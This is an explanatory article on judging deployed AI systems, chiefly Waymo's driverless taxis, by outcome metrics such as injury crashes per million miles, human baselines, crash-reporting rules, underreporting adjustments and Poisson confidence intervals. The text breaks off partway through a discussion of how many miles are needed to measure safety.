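# Judging deployed AI systems by their results: accident rates, incident rates and user trust

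## What outcome metrics are and how they differ from tests

An outcome metric measures what happens once an artificial intelligence (AI) system is in use. For a driverless car, it might be crashes per million miles; for a program that reads mammograms, missed cancers per thousand women screened; and for a chatbot, harmful conversations per million. Regulators, companies and researchers use these figures to judge whether a system is safe enough, or good enough, to stay in service. They also have test scores, which come from trials that a developer or an outside laboratory runs before release, and process evidence, which is the record of how people built and checked the system. Process evidence includes design documents, audits, and the structured arguments that engineers call safety cases.

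Driverless taxis are a good example of the difference because all three kinds of evidence about them are at least partly public. Their software is an automated driving system (ADS), which does all of the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, without needing a human to supervise it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published a test result, an outline of its safety case and a crash record.

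### The taxi's test score

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that Waymo ran on its software before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Staff acted out dangerous moments on a closed track, such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd into the road or someone jumping from the back of a delivery truck, and recorded what the car's sensors picked up. Engineers then replayed the recordings in simulation with the new software driving, sometimes shifting the other road users to make a collision harder to avoid. When a scene was too dangerous or impractical to stage, they generated the sensor data too. The full set for the two cities contained more than 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

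The test compared the software with a computer model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the hazard. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The software passed the test, which required it to do at least as well as the model driver in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, both at avoiding collisions and at avoiding collisions likely to cause serious injury.

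This result can't be converted into a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often each occurs on real streets and cover only situations that somebody thought to include. Waymo's reviewers examined 419 cases from road testing in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation suggested that a collision would otherwise have followed. About a quarter of them (106) matched no scenario in the library, and many of those involved cars leaving parking spots or driveways in unexpected ways. The engineers added new scenarios to cover them. A score can also get worse for a good reason. One software release had more simulated collisions in a group of pedestrian scenarios because it braked early and hard where the previous release had passed close by.

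Some tests produce a figure that looks like a crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. Part of the test resembled a driving exam with 14 skills, and a single collision meant failing that skill. The software passed six. It never hit a person crossing at a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of cases where the person crossed elsewhere.

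Liu and colleagues then ran the software in simulated traffic. Crashes are so rare in ordinary driving that even a simulator would need an enormous number of miles to produce enough of them, so the researchers made the surrounding cars attempt dangerous manoeuvres far more often than real drivers do. They corrected for this with importance sampling, which gives each crash less weight the more the simulation raised its odds. They estimated about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. They do not suggest that commercial systems are this bad, and note that the open-source program may not match Waymo's.

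The figure has the same units as a crash record, but it is a forecast, and its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. There is some reason to trust it, because simulated human drivers with no self-driving car among them crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the Michigan data. But this comparison only checks how the simulated drivers behave around other human drivers, not around a self-driving car.

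### The taxi's safety case

Under the international car-safety standard ISO 26262, a safety case must include an argument that the list of safety requirements is complete and that development work gives evidence that the product meets them. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) breaks a safety case into a goal, an argument and the evidence for the argument. For a driverless taxi the goal is usually the "absence of unreasonable risk", the industry's working definition of safety.

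*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether to release new software. The collision test is one of them. Others cover cybersecurity, obedience to traffic rules, predicted collisions per million miles, and how often the car gets stranded or stops where it should not. The safety case documents this procedure, along with checks on whether it is sound and whether staff follow it. Test scores are therefore part of the safety case's evidence.

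Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number, so much depends on the judgement of the people who approve a release. They also acknowledge that their paper omits the numerical targets, which means an outsider can learn what Waymo checks but not how good a result has to be.

Audits partly make up for this. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had spent several months comparing Waymo's safety case programme with industry standards and best practices. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has a respectable procedure, but weaker evidence about injuries, because a company might follow such a procedure and still approve a bad driver. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that standards and design rules in general bear on safety only indirectly.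 The research organisation RAND carried out that study at the request of Uber's self-driving unit.

### The taxi's crash rate

The outcome metric for the same taxi is its injury crashes per million miles on public roads. The arithmetic is short:

*incident rate = number of events ÷ exposure*

*difference from baseline = (system's rate − baseline rate) ÷ baseline rate*

Exposure is the amount of use in which an event could have happened. For cars it is normally miles driven, for a screening program the number of patients screened, and for a chatbot the number of conversations. It has to be in the formula because a growing service can have more crashes even as it becomes safer. Suppose a fleet has 40 injury crashes in 50 million miles one year and 60 in 100 million miles the next. The count rises by half, but the rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6 per million miles.

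The formula needs a baseline because 0.6 alone doesn't show whether a result is good. This is usually a human baseline, the rate at which people doing the same task produce the same event. Waymo says its comparison comes from "4 simple counts": crashes and miles for the automated cars, and crashes and miles for the comparison group. By its figures through June 2026, the taxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

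That baseline sets a different standard from the model driver in the collision test. It covers the drivers actually on the road in those areas, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. A car could crash much less often than these drivers and still do worse than a sober person who never looks away. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would also be useful, but Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so the rate can't be calculated.

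Some miles are also riskier than others. A car has fewer chances to hit someone in a mile on an empty suburban road at noon than in a mile past a row of bars at closing time. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues therefore insist that both rates in a comparison come from the same driving conditions, and they list other possible denominators, such as hours of driving or city blocks. When exposure is very small, they advise against computing a rate at all. A single crash in a small trial is better treated as a case study, and engineers may still learn a great deal from it.

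Favarò and colleagues separate the three kinds of evidence by when each applies. Tests and engineering analysis support a forecast before release, and observation on the road later confirms the forecast or fails to. They complain that people often confuse the two. Waymo makes the same distinction about its own crash record. It treats a low crash rate as showing a benefit, but it decides whether a new release is "safe enough" through its safety framework and safety case, before the release has a crash record.

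Regulators also require both testing and monitoring of results. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management systems, test environments that meet strict credibility criteria, and continuous monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. A good crash record cannot replace the other requirements. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules take a safety-case approach.

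### Leading and lagging indicators

Crashes, injuries, deaths and repair bills are lagging indicators because they record harm that has already occurred. A leading indicator is a measurable sign of danger that appears before any harm occurs. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues discuss several for cars, including near misses, broken traffic rules, sudden braking, and "time to collision", the seconds left before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. Leading indicators can also be rates, such as red lights run per thousand miles. These rates measure danger on real roads, but they are still a proxy for injuries.

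Cars run red lights far more often than they injure people, so it takes fewer miles to measure a reliable rate of red-light running than a reliable injury rate. But it is hard to know whether such violations are a good stand-in for injuries. Human drivers who break traffic rules go on to have more crashes, and failing to yield is one of the strongest predictors. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues think it reasonable to assume the same of automated cars for now, but they warn that the link might not hold. Software may break rules for quite different reasons than people do.

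Some leading indicators are worse than others. California requires companies that test automated cars to report "disengagements", which are times when the system hands over control or a safety driver takes it. A safety driver who knows these are counted has a reason to delay taking over, even when taking over would be safer. Disengagements also have no human baseline, because ordinary drivers have no automated system to disengage. A human baseline is possible in principle for traffic violations, but Fraade-Blanar and colleagues found no existing data on how many ordinary drivers commit per mile.

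Leading indicators thus provide earlier but less certain evidence than lagging ones. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a British study of how a regulator could track automated vehicles in service, concludes that a single measure from traffic statistics is not enough and that a regulator needs both kinds of indicator.

### Where the method comes from

Most of this approach predates driverless cars. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) places their crash rates in a line of after-the-fact studies of seat belts, airbags and electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep a skidding car on course. Researchers have also studied automatic emergency braking this way. According to Waymo's summary of that work, it cuts crashes in which a car hits the one ahead by about half, though these make up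 only about a quarter of all crashes. Such studies often pool cars from several manufacturers to have enough crashes to count. An ADS differs from emergency braking in that it replaces the human driver rather than assisting one.

Medicine has a similar practice of monitoring drugs after approval. A regulator may approve a drug based on trials with a few thousand patients. A side effect that affects one patient in fifty thousand will probably not appear in those trials, and is discovered only when doctors report what happens to the much larger number of people who take the drug afterwards.

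### Why people turn to outcomes, and what it costs

The simplest reason to judge AI systems by outcomes is that people care about outcomes directly. They care how a driverless taxi did on a test track only because it helps predict whether the taxi will hurt someone. RAND researchers wrote that "perhaps the most logical way to assess safety" is to drive the cars in real traffic and watch how they perform.

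Outsiders also need less understanding of a system to judge it by its outcomes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes modern driving software as a black box whose failures are hard to predict. It cites research in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is right, tests that concentrate on strange and rare situations may miss the conditions in which most crashes happen. A crash count includes crashes whether or not anyone foresaw their causes.

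Track tests can also treat the software as a black box, but the tester still needs access to it. Calculating a crash rate requires only a list of crashes and a mileage figure. This matters because, as Blumenthal observes in *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does. Blumenthal also calls measurement the "gold standard but elusive", partly for lack of lagging measures.

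The main drawback of outcome metrics is that harm has to occur before anyone can count it. A thousand miles on public roads might have been enough to assess the open-source program, but would have involved about three crashes. Good systems take longer to measure. Waymo has driven 271 million driverless miles but still publishes no separate figure for deaths, because that is too few for a meaningful comparison.

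One reply is that waiting also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than holding them back for years until they were much safer. This is a fair argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that the cars are already slightly safer at release, when the new software has no record of its own. The assurance has to come from tests and process evidence, which are also limited. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues write of a demonstration before release that "at best, it shows the vehicle is not unsafe".

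Turning the formula into a credible figure takes several decisions. Evaluators have to choose which events count and work out how much exposure they need before a rate means anything. They also need a fair comparison with human drivers, which is harder to make when an operator withholds its mileage or crash details. In medicine, a doctor usually stands between the AI and the patient, so researchers have to separate the AI's effect from the doctor's. For chatbots and AI agents, evaluators must decide what to count at all, and they have to measure user trust against whether the system deserved it. These issues need to be settled before it makes sense to ask what a good record leaves out, whether good results can replace an explanation of how a system works, and what the law should make operators publish so that others can check.

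## Choosing which events to count

The definition of a crash can change the total a great deal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that companies had reported to the US government because an ADS was driving. Police records of human drivers' crashes leave out many minor bumps, so Jang needed to know how many of the 828 were serious enough to compare with them. The count was 103 if a crash had to involve an airbag deployment or at least a suspected minor injury, and 295, including doubtful cases, if it had to be one that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

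### The severity ladder

Road safety researchers usually grade crashes by the harm they do. The bottom rung of the ladder is any contact that does damage, however slight. Above it come police-reportable crashes, meaning those that an ordinary driver could be expected to report, then crashes with any injury, an airbag deployment, a serious injury and finally a death. The order is rough, since an airbag can fire without anyone being hurt, but events generally get rarer towards the top. Waymo's figures through June 2026 imply the following counts for three of the rungs, over 271 million miles:

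| Event | Waymo's taxis | Average human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | −95% |

A new fleet that crashed at the human rate could expect nearly four injury crashes in its first million miles, but only about one serious-injury crash in five million. A small operator can therefore learn something about injuries fairly soon, but may wait years to learn much about the outcomes people fear most, and longest for deaths. Road crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, according to *Fatality Facts 2024*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated that Americans had 14.2 million crashes in 2019,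 or about 390 for each person killed.

Counting every reported collision gives the quickest answer, but mostly about dents and scratches. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo adds that nobody can yet estimate with much certainty how often human drivers have collisions this minor, so there is no good human baseline for Waymo's rate of all reported collisions per mile.

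Airbag deployments are easier to count than injuries because it is clear whether an airbag fired. A passenger with a sore neck may not mention it, and if they do, somebody has to decide whether it was an injury.

### Whose injury, and whose crash

Evaluators must also decide whether to count harm to anyone or only to people in the automated car. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its vehicle. In its airbag figures, crashes in which the taxi's own airbag fired were 95% rarer than for human drivers, but crashes in which any vehicle's airbag fired were only 82% rarer. The 95% figure looks better, but it leaves out the people in the other car.

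Counting injuries to anyone doesn't fully solve the problem, because a driverless taxi is often empty. Jang found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes. In a set of 167 that Jang compared with human crashes, 14% of those with an empty taxi injured someone, against 44% of those with a passenger. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human crashes to empty cars, though taxis with passengers may also drive different routes at different speeds. Having fewer people on board reduces injuries but isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply for the headline result, and another reason to publish results for more than one type of crash.

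Evaluators also have to decide whether to count all crashes or only those the system caused. Waymo counts them all and says fault is a legal question, so its record includes many crashes in which someone else ran into a taxi. Among the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are equal, because every rear-end crash between two drivers has one who hits and one who is hit.

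Counting only the system's own mistakes would require someone to assign blame, and the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model decide from these descriptions which vehicle struck the other, with instructions to ignore fault and go by the point of contact. In 26 crashes, the separately recorded contact areas showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only seven. Counting every crash avoids this slant. It also includes the crashes of a car that brakes so abruptly that other drivers keep running into it.

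Waymo excludes two kinds of event from its comparison. It leaves out crashes in which a taxi was hit while legally parked, because police databases list a parked car as an object rather than as a vehicle in the crash. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the taxi, even when the taxi allegedly contributed, for instance by swerving and making two other cars collide. Both exclusions make the comparison fairer because they match how police count human crashes. But automated cars might cause crashes of the second kind more often than people do, and the comparison would not show it. Publishing a separate count of those crashes would help.

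The last of these decisions is to count deaths along with serious injuries, which is why the category includes the words "or worse". Counting only serious injuries would make a system look safer if its crashes tended to kill people instead. American police grade injuries on a scale that includes A for incapacitating and K for killed, and Waymo counts both. It takes the grades from police reports, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. With only three crashes in the category, one or two unknowns could change the rate noticeably.

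### The Standing General Order

Most counts of driverless crashes in the United States start from the Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026 and include carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. It covers both automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road.

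The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle counts as involved if it contributed to the crash, even if it touched nothing. NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it kept the definition broad so that companies would have fewer judgement calls to make. The duty to report begins when a company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. The duty covers only crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

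| Deadline | What triggers a report |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death; a person taken to hospital; a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user struck; an airbag deployment; for automated driving systems only, a vehicle towed away |
| The 15th of the following month (automated driving systems only) | Property damage likely to exceed $1,000; or less damage, if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |

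A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The earlier, stricter version set a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes and required a report of every crash involving an engaged ADS, however small the damage. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency dropped the one-day rule because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency itself often took several days to follow up. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives an example of the new damage threshold. If another car bumps an automated one, doing under $1,000 of damage and no other serious harm, the company no longer has to report it. NHTSA wanted to exclude such cases because they seldom gave it anything to investigate. That's a sensible reason, but the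 change means that a fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect the new rule as much as better driving.

The change also leaves a small gap in injury counts. According to Waymo's page, companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the order as written covers such a crash only if someone goes to hospital or the property damage meets one of the monthly tests. Suppose another car taps a stationary taxi, the passenger complains of a sore neck but goes home, and the damage is slight. The order doesn't seem to require a report. Waymo may well file one anyway, but another operator might not.

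Several faults in the data can make a simple count of rows misleading. Jang began with 3,773 filings about automated driving systems and ended with 2,668 distinct crashes on public roads. Of the filings removed, 437 were superseded versions of a report, 363 duplicated another report of the same crash, and the rest described crashes in parking lots or lacked confirmation that the system was engaged. Since June 2025, one company can usually file on behalf of all those involved, which should reduce the duplicates.

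A tow doesn't indicate the same severity for an automated car as for the other vehicle in a crash. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, although the automated car was usually stationary when struck. This is probably because operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, perhaps due to a knocked sensor, even if a human could have driven it home. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes appeared to make up about ten times as large a share of automated crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

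Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. Jang found that filtering the 2021 to 2024 crashes for "none" returned 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page warns of other limits. First reports may be incomplete or wrong. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit a lot of data can report more crashes than a competitor simply because it learns of more. This is mainly a problem for driver assistance in privately owned cars. Companies don't have to give their mileage, and they may ask to keep parts of a report confidential. NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, and says it did not design it for comparing companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes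 watching for incidents from comparing risks. The order nevertheless produces the best public list of events available, though the list needs cleaning and has to be combined with mileage from another source.

### Crashes that police never record

Police records, by contrast, leave out many crashes by human drivers. The damage threshold for a police report is $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas, so a crash that causes $500 of damage belongs in police records in Phoenix but not in Los Angeles. Drivers also settle many crashes privately or ignore them. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that about 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Comparing every crash that a driverless fleet reports, however minor, with the human crashes in police records would therefore make the fleet look much worse than it is.

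Researchers deal with this through an underreporting adjustment:

*estimated crashes = police-recorded crashes ÷ (1 − share unreported)*

To account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, Waymo multiplies the police figure by 1.47 in its any-injury baseline. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%.

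Waymo's page gives the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and cites Blincoe and colleagues for both. They wrote "nearly 60 percent", so 69.7% may be a misprint for 59.7%. The page's figures for unreported injury crashes, 32% and 31.9%, differ only by rounding, so the error doesn't affect Waymo's injury comparison. It would affect a comparison of property-damage crashes. Adjusting for unreported crashes multiplies the police count by 2.5 at 60% and by 3.3 at 69.7%, so using the higher figure would raise the human baseline by about a third.

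A single national percentage is also crude, because reporting varies by type of crash and by place. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) puts the unreported share at 77% for passenger vehicles in rear-end crashes with only property damage, well above the general 60%. Automated cars are often hit in crashes of this kind. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites studies finding that about two-thirds of road injuries in Queensland had no matching police record, and a French study estimating that police recorded 38% of road injuries.

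Underreporting is less of a problem for serious injuries. Blincoe and colleagues believe that American police learn of virtually all the most severe injuries, and Waymo does not adjust its human baseline for underreporting of serious injuries or airbag deployments. But police in New Zealand recorded fewer than two-thirds of vehicle occupants hospitalized after crashes. If American police also miss some serious injuries, Waymo's human baseline is too low and its advantage in avoiding such injuries is larger than it appears.

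### Early measures and final outcomes

Researchers can judge a program that reads mammograms by three outcomes of increasing severity: cancers found at screening, interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), and deaths from breast cancer. They can count detections within weeks. Counting interval cancers takes until the next round of screening, often two years later, and a difference in deaths may take a decade or more to appear. A Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography reported detections and interval cancers.

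A surrogate outcome is an early measure that stands in for a later one. It is useful only if improving it reliably improves the final outcome, and improving detection often does not. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. A program that finds more of them will have a higher detection rate, and more women will have surgery, without anyone living longer. Something like this happened with thyroid cancer in South Korea, where widespread ultrasound screening raised diagnoses about fifteenfold in two decades while deaths hardly changed.

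Interval cancers are a better surrogate because they include tumours that screening missed and tumours that grew quickly. If interval cancers become less common, screening is probably catching cancers that matter. But deaths may not fall, since treatment might have worked just as well a year later.

Counts of less severe crashes are surrogates too, and Waymo's record shows how they can mislead. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. Three is a small number, and the human ratio depends partly on the adjustment for underreporting, but the mix of crashes could plausibly explain the difference. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes (88) were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections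 was 96% below the human baseline.

The surrogate was too pessimistic here, but it could just as easily be too optimistic for a system with a different weakness. A car that rarely got bumped in slow traffic but misjudged oncoming vehicles when turning left would have a low rate of minor crashes, which would look reassuring until serious crashes began to accumulate. Evaluators who must rely on an early measure should check it against the final outcome as soon as they have enough data, and do so separately for each kind of system.

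### Writing a definition that two people would apply alike

A carefully worded definition can still be applied inconsistently. Jang wrote a rubric for deciding whether a crash was police-reportable and gave it to a language model, then edited 50 crash descriptions to see whether the model's answers changed when they should. Adding a trigger named in the rubric, such as an injury or an airbag deployment, raised the rating in at least 94% of cases. But edits that the rubric said to ignore, such as changing the operator's name, changed the rating about 18% of the time. IIHS sorted some of the same reports and judged 21.6% reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 26.8% for Jang's model.

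The descriptions caused larger errors than the rubric did. In 512 crashes, the company had named a police agency in a separate field of the form, but the model rated 237 of them not reportable because the written description contained no mention of the police.

A definition has a better chance of producing the same count in different hands if its authors do the following:

- Say whose harm counts, and grade each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved.
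- Set severity as a minimum ("serious injury or worse"), so that the gravest cases can't drop out.
- Say how the system must be connected to the event. For a car, this means how recently it was driving, whether contact is necessary and whether fault matters.
- List the exclusions, such as parked cars or private land, and apply the same ones to the human baseline.
- Name the record that settles each fact. Use a fixed field or a police report where possible, and the operator's own description only as a last resort.
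- Avoid triggers that depend on company policy, such as the towing of the operator's own vehicles.
- Publish the number of "unknown" cases instead of quietly treating them as harmless.
- Explain how to merge several reports of one event, and mark the date of any rule change on the published series.
- Have two people classify the same sample separately, publish how often they agree, and rewrite the rule wherever they don't.

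## Turning counts into rates, and how much data that takes

A growing fleet's crash count can rise while its crash rate falls, as happened at Waymo in the first half of 2026. Waymo's figures for December 2025 imply about 119 injury crashes since its driverless service began, and its figures for June 2026 imply 183. Over the same period, its total mileage grew from 170.7 million to 271.3 million, partly because Waymo added Atlanta to the comparison, and the rate fell from about 0.70 to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

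### Choosing the exposure unit

A good exposure unit rises in proportion to the chances for harm and is recorded for both sides of the comparison. Miles meet both conditions for cars. Trips may suit a passenger better, because a taxi also drives empty. Suppose a taxi drives three miles to reach a passenger who wants to go five. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a million such trips would involve about 5.4 injury crashes. People driving themselves the same five miles, at the human rate of 3.77, would have about 19. The taxi would therefore have 72% fewer injury crashes per trip, compared with 82% fewer per mile. The per-mile figure describes the driving, while the per-trip figure is more relevant to someone choosing between a taxi and their own car.

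Similar choices come up elsewhere. A woman who attends screening every two years counts as one patient but several screenings. A chatbot's yearly risk per user can be much higher than its risk per conversation. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful and everyone ran the same risk, a person who had 500 conversations a year would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one harmful conversation that year. Companies can also lower some rates by changing how they define the unit. If a chatbot started a new conversation after every pause, its rate per conversation would fall without any reduction in harm.

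### Crashes and crashed vehicles

It is easy to compare a fleet with the wrong human rate, because national statistics usually give the number of crashes and a fleet's record gives the number of its own vehicles that crashed. In 2022, American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles, or 3.2 million million:

*crashes per million miles = 5,930,496 ÷ 3,200,000 = 1.9*

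*crashed vehicles per million miles = 10,528,849 ÷ 3,200,000 = 3.3*

The fair comparison for a fleet is 3.3. When a taxi collides with a private car, the fleet's record counts one crashed vehicle, and its mileage includes only the taxi's miles. The national mileage covers both vehicles in a typical crash, so the national count has to include both too.

Waymo illustrates this with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles, although each car crashed once in 100 miles. Now suppose a fleet's only car drives 100 miles and collides with a vehicle outside the fleet. Comparing its rate of one per 100 miles with the half a crash per 100 miles would make the fleet look twice as dangerous, even though its car crashed as often per mile as each of the other two. With the national figures, a fleet with 2.5 crashed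 vehicles per million miles is about a quarter better than human drivers, but would look about a third worse against the 1.9 crashes per million miles.

Counting vehicles also means counting a collision between two cars from the same fleet twice. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions two such crashes, both minor sideswipes between Cruise vehicles in the spring of 2023.

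Counting injured people instead would be misleading because the number hurt per fleet mile falls as a fleet grows, even if the driving is no better, since more of its crashes involve two of its own cars. The federal crash reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people injured, so nobody can calculate this rate from them.

Companies sometimes advertise miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. The two contain the same information, but differences in miles per crash are hard to interpret. Waymo quotes an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of recommendations for studies of this kind. One system goes 1 million miles per crash against a baseline of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a baseline of 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first cuts crashes per million miles from 1.33 to 1, a 25% reduction, and the second cuts them from 4 to 2, a 50%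 reduction. Miles per crash is also undefined for a fleet that hasn't crashed yet.

### How much a count varies by chance

A fleet whose driving never changed would still have more crashes in some months than in others. Statisticians usually describe this variation with the Poisson distribution. If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them is

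*P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!*

where *m* is the average number to expect, that is, the true rate multiplied by the exposure. A fleet that averages two crashes a month will have none in about one month out of seven, and four or more about equally often. Neither kind of month is evidence that anything has changed.

An evaluator has the opposite problem of knowing the count but not the true rate. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the count reasonably well. Its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have the same chance. The next table shows these intervals for the crashes that Teoh and his co-authors judged police-reportable or possibly so.

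| Waymo's driverless record, 2021–2024 | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% confidence interval | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cities together | 64 | 49.957 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.64 | 4.06 |
| Austin alone | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 | 0.4 to 13 | 3.48 |

Across the four cities, even the top of Waymo's interval is far below the human rate, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its rate of injury crashes there was 84% below the human baseline.

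The precision of a rate depends mainly on the number of events. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the rate, is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. With 64 crashes, the margin is about 25% either way. Reducing it to 20% takes 96 crashes, and halving any margin takes four times as many crashes. A safer fleet has to drive further to have the same number of crashes, so its rate is harder to measure.

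This shortcut fails for small counts. For Austin's two crashes, it gives a range of about −0.8 to 4.8, but the number of crashes can't be negative. Waymo uses the exact method for its published rates.

The Poisson model also assumes that one crash doesn't make another more likely, which isn't always true of cars that share software. In April 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a Chinese service, stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that this seems to have caused several crashes. When crashes cluster like this, a Poisson interval is too narrow. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, since a company can update the software in every car.

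Splitting the record by release and by city would help with that, but the pieces soon become very small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) addresses this problem for insurers, who have to set a price for each place. Its data covered 648 Waymo crashes in 116 million miles, but more than 90% of the miles were in three metropolitan areas, and each area's miles were spread thinly over many software versions and quarters. Jang used an old insurance method, a weighted average of a city's own rate and the rate for all cities combined, which gives the city's own record more weight as it grows. The cities' own records received weights of only 0.12 to 0.46, so even with 116 million miles of data, more than half of each estimate came from the combined rate. These averages predicted crashes much better than treating each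 city separately.

### When nothing has happened yet

A record with no events still provides some information. If the true rate is *r* and the exposure is *n*, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing no events as *e^(−rn)*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

*e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Under the rule of three, if no events occur in *n* units of exposure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 divided by *n*. For example, a drug trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect rules out a rate above one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 50,000 would take 150,000 patients with no cases.

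*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

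That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a rate precisely, and to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. Their results, all at 95% confidence, are below.

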